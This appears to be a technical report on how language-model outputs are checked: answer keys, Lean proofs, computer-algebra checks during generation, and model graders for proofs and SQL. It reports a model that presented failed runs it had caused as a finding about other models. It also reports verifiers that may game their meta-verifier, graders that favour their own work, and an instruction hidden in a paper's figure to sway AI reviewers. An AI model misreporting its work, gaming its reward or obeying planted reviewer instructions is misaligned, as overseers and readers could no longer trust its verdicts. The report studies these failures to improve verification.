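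The benefit can be narrow. Over three cycles of SAPO, the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.4% to 34.2%, but its accuracy on MATH stayed between 5.4% and 6.0%. VibeThinker does less well where knowledge matters as much as reasoning. It scores 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while several of the larger models it rivals in mathematics score above 80%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can hold compact reasoning skills but not a wide range of facts. If so, training a small model in mathematics won't give it the knowledge to check factual claims.

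S2R examined self-checking outside mathematics most closely. Ma and colleagues tested their mathematics model on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, and FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning. On StrategyQA, the model still detected 72% of its wrong answers after reinforcement learning. On FOLIO, it detected 32% after fine-tuning and 29% after reinforcement learning, less than half the rate in mathematics.

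This weakness doesn't show in final accuracy. S2R training raised the model's FOLIO score from 37.9% to 61.6%, but the trained model's rates of repair and spoiling imply that revision changed the score by less than one point. Qwen's own instruction-trained model also scored 61.6%. S2R training had made the model better at answering logic questions without making it good at noticing its errors on them. Ma and colleagues conclude that detecting errors in a new field may require training labels from that field.

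## Checks used in practice: proof checkers, code, tools and model graders

The training experiments took most of their verdicts from answer keys, but people mostly use models on problems whose answers nobody has recorded. A working system then needs another check, and a pass means something different for each kind:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the recorded one | The reasoning |
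| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Its output on every other input |
| Computer algebra | The two sides of an equation agree at the values tried | Whether the equation helps solve the problem |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Model grader | A model found no serious mistake | Anything the model overlooked |

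### Right answers with faulty reasoning

The program that checked Game of 24 passed solutions with a false intermediate step. An answer key would likewise pass a calculation that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. The answer is correct but the method is invalid, since cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that, on GSM8K, choosing solutions with trained scorers led to fewer right answers with faulty reasoning than majority voting did. Their best results were a final-answer error of 12.7% and a reasoning error of 3.4% among solutions with right answers, down from previous bests of 16.8% and 14.0%. Outcome supervision alone did about as well as process supervision on final answers, but getting the steps right required either step labels or a learned scoring model that imitated them.

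How much sound reasoning matters depends on the use. Someone calculating how much dog food to buy for a kennel needs only the number, but a student who will reuse the method needs sound steps. A mathematician writing a proof has no separate final answer to compare, because the result is the proof itself.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code. According to lecture notes from MIT, the only part of Lean that has to be trusted is the kernel, which checks the finished proof. A proof that passes is therefore reliable whether a person or a language model found it, and however unreliable the search was.

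Formal checking has also become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can check their own theorems in Lean if they pay for access to a leading AI model.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, about 45% of them accompanied by formal proofs in Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and one to correct an obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors.

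None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. This is weak evidence for formal checking, because all three withdrawals came from one error and more than half of the papers had no code. The stronger argument is that Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, whether they come from a wrong sign or a subtler mistake.

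### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it would compile.

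That slip does little harm, since nobody can prove the false version. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If a theorem about whole numbers accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd, no number qualifies, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean accepts a proof that doesn't establish the intended result.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of these definitions, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable, because many mistakes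 would have made the statement false and so impossible to prove, but a proof doesn't rule out mistakes that made the statement too easy.

Lean code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI results with code, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, comes with code for one of its corollaries.

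Someone must then compile the code, which can take a lot of memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory before Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers should also check the axioms, according to a discussion in the Lean community (2025), because Lean accepts axioms without proof and a proof could include an extra axiom that assumes the hardest part of the theorem. The kernel may have faults too. In 2026, its developers fixed one that affected soundness, the guarantee that Lean accepts only valid proofs.

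Software has the same gap between statement and intention. The Axon compiler, which Claude Code wrote, comes with machine-checked proofs that the code it generates is correct, and its developers also describe tests and audits. Levine (2026), introducing *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* to a compiler newsgroup, found it "a wee bit aggressive" to suggest that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties that someone wrote down, so a test of a single input can still reveal a requirement that everyone forgot.

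### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Most mathematical writing has no formal version, so a grader has to read the text itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a verifier to do this. It lists the problems in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verifier for matching experts' scores on a set of proofs.

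This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can correctly score a bad proof 0 while reporting a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and added its judgment to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

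Checking the verifier's complaints reduces false alarms, but it can't reduce missed errors, because a report that lists no problems gives the meta-verifier nothing to check. To catch missed errors when labelling new proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and passed it only if no run produced a complaint that held up when checked. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight independent runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time.

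However, readings by the same model are not independent. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. Repeated readings will therefore not catch a flaw that the verifier cannot recognise.

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for training a proof-writing model, which was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs accurately. With a great deal of computation per problem, this model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. So a model can learn to check long informal arguments, at least when its training relies on expert scores and it is far larger than the models in the SCORE experiments.

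### Checking equations while the model writes

It takes less compute to check only what a program can check, as T1 did for finished solutions. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) does this while the model is still writing. A program picks out each equation as it appears and computes both sides, substituting sample numbers for any variables. If the two sides disagree, the program deletes everything the model wrote after that line, adds a note saying that the line is wrong and giving the two values, and lets the model continue. It intervenes at most three times per problem.

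The program skips definitions such as x = θ/A. It also skips equations such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which hold only for certain values of x. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no second model.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
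|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |

The last two columns account for nearly all the improvement. For Qwen3-30B, a 10.2-point gain on 53.1% of answers contributes 5.4 of the 5.6 points gained overall. The smallest model benefited least because the program flagged fewer of its answers and the flags helped it less.

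These gains are modest, but the models wrote only 6–7% more text to achieve them, which is less than one extra attempt per problem would require. Most of Qwen3-30B's improvement came on problems that it solved on only some attempts, where an algebra mistake could decide the result.

A flagged line did not always mean a wrong answer. Without checks, Qwen3-30B was right 62.4% of the time, and the same rule would have flagged more than half of its answers, so at least 15% of them contained a flagged line and were still right. Either the model had corrected its own error or the flag was mistaken. The SCORE refiner would have made many of those answers wrong. Here the model only had to reconsider one line, which is probably why the interruptions did so little harm.

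The program checks each equation without reference to the problem, so it does not detect a misread question, a poor strategy, or a correct calculation from a false premise. In Game of 24, the opening move 4 + 9 = 13 would pass even if it made 24 unreachable.

### Judging database queries

A weak automatic check can be of little use in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 questions and took the most frequent one. This query returned the same result as a human-written reference for 45.1% of the questions.

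Richardson then compared signals that might identify the correct queries without the reference. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random correct query scores above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Agreement among the eight queries | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
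| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.82 |

Whether the query ran was useless as a signal of correctness, because a successful run confirms little beyond valid syntax. A query that filters for the wrong year runs as well as one that filters for the right year.

The two strongest judges, Claude and GPT-4o, came from different companies, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so they often disagreed about which queries were doubtful. This supports using verifiers from more than one provider, which the measurements across model pairs had not settled. But Claude alone was hardly better than GPT-4o at judging a query by another OpenAI model. The benefit came from combining the two, and averaging any two imperfect judges would probably provide some of it. The two also expressed confidence differently, which may have lowered the correlation.

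Even the combined score is far from guaranteeing a correct answer. Richardson used it to decide whether to answer or decline each question. With a target error rate of 30%, the system answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. Agreement among samples could not identify any low-risk group.

Asking the generator to review and revise its own query once raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence was at least 90% for 99% of its revised queries.

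Richardson also trained smaller verifiers on 6,400 labelled queries. On databases like those in training, they matched GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. On unfamiliar databases they fell to about 0.66, and neither a larger model nor more varied training data closed the gap. GPT-4o, with no special training, averaged 0.71 on those databases. A small trained verifier could therefore work well for a company with one fixed database, while a service that must handle any customer's database needs GPT-4o. With an error target of 20%, one of the trained verifiers let the system answer 21% of questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

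### Graders that prefer their own work

A model can also be a poor judge of its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard for an employee.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure of self-review in an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

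Models also tend to favour their own work over that of others. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Some of this preference could be justified, since a strong model's output may be better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the bias remains after researchers account for quality, and that it extends to models of the same family. This may be because models favour a familiar style.

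This bias matters most when a grader compares its own work with work from another source, because it may keep its own draft over a better correction. When a model ranks ten of its own solutions, they all benefit from the bias, so the order need not change.

The text under review can also contain instructions that manipulate a model grader. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a since-retracted journal article with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters matching the graph's colour. The instruction asked for a balanced but favourable review. A proof checker has no comparable weakness, because it would reject a request for approval as an invalid proof step.

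### What to measure before relying on a verifier

A designer can find out how far to trust a verifier by testing it on solutions from the generator it will judge. The test needs a more reliable source of verdicts, such as an answer key, a fuller set of tests or an expert reader. By comparing the verifier's verdicts with these, the designer can count missed errors and false alarms separately.

The solutions have to come from the actual generator because, as the pairing experiments showed, a verifier can catch most of one model's errors but few of another's. The verifier therefore has to be tested again whenever the generator is replaced.

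Averages across easy and hard problems can mislead too. Suppose a verifier misses 5% of errors on easy problems and 50% on hard ones. In a test with 80 wrong solutions to easy problems and 20 to hard ones, it misses 14% overall. If users send harder problems and the proportions reverse, the same verifier misses 41%.

The test also has to be large enough. By the earlier calculation, a generator that is right 40% of the time can reach 95% accuracy through resampling only if the verifier misses at most 3.2% of errors. To be 95% confident that the verifier meets that limit, a designer would need to test it on about 94 wrong solutions and see it reject them all. If it misses one, the test needs about 150 wrong solutions. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, finding 94 wrong solutions means labelling roughly 157, and each level of difficulty needs its own set.

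If the verifier gives a score, the designer should choose the threshold on one set of solutions and measure the errors on another, as Richardson did, because a threshold looks better on the data used to choose it. If the system revises rejected answers, the designer also needs to know how often the refiner corrects wrong answers and how often it makes correct answers wrong.
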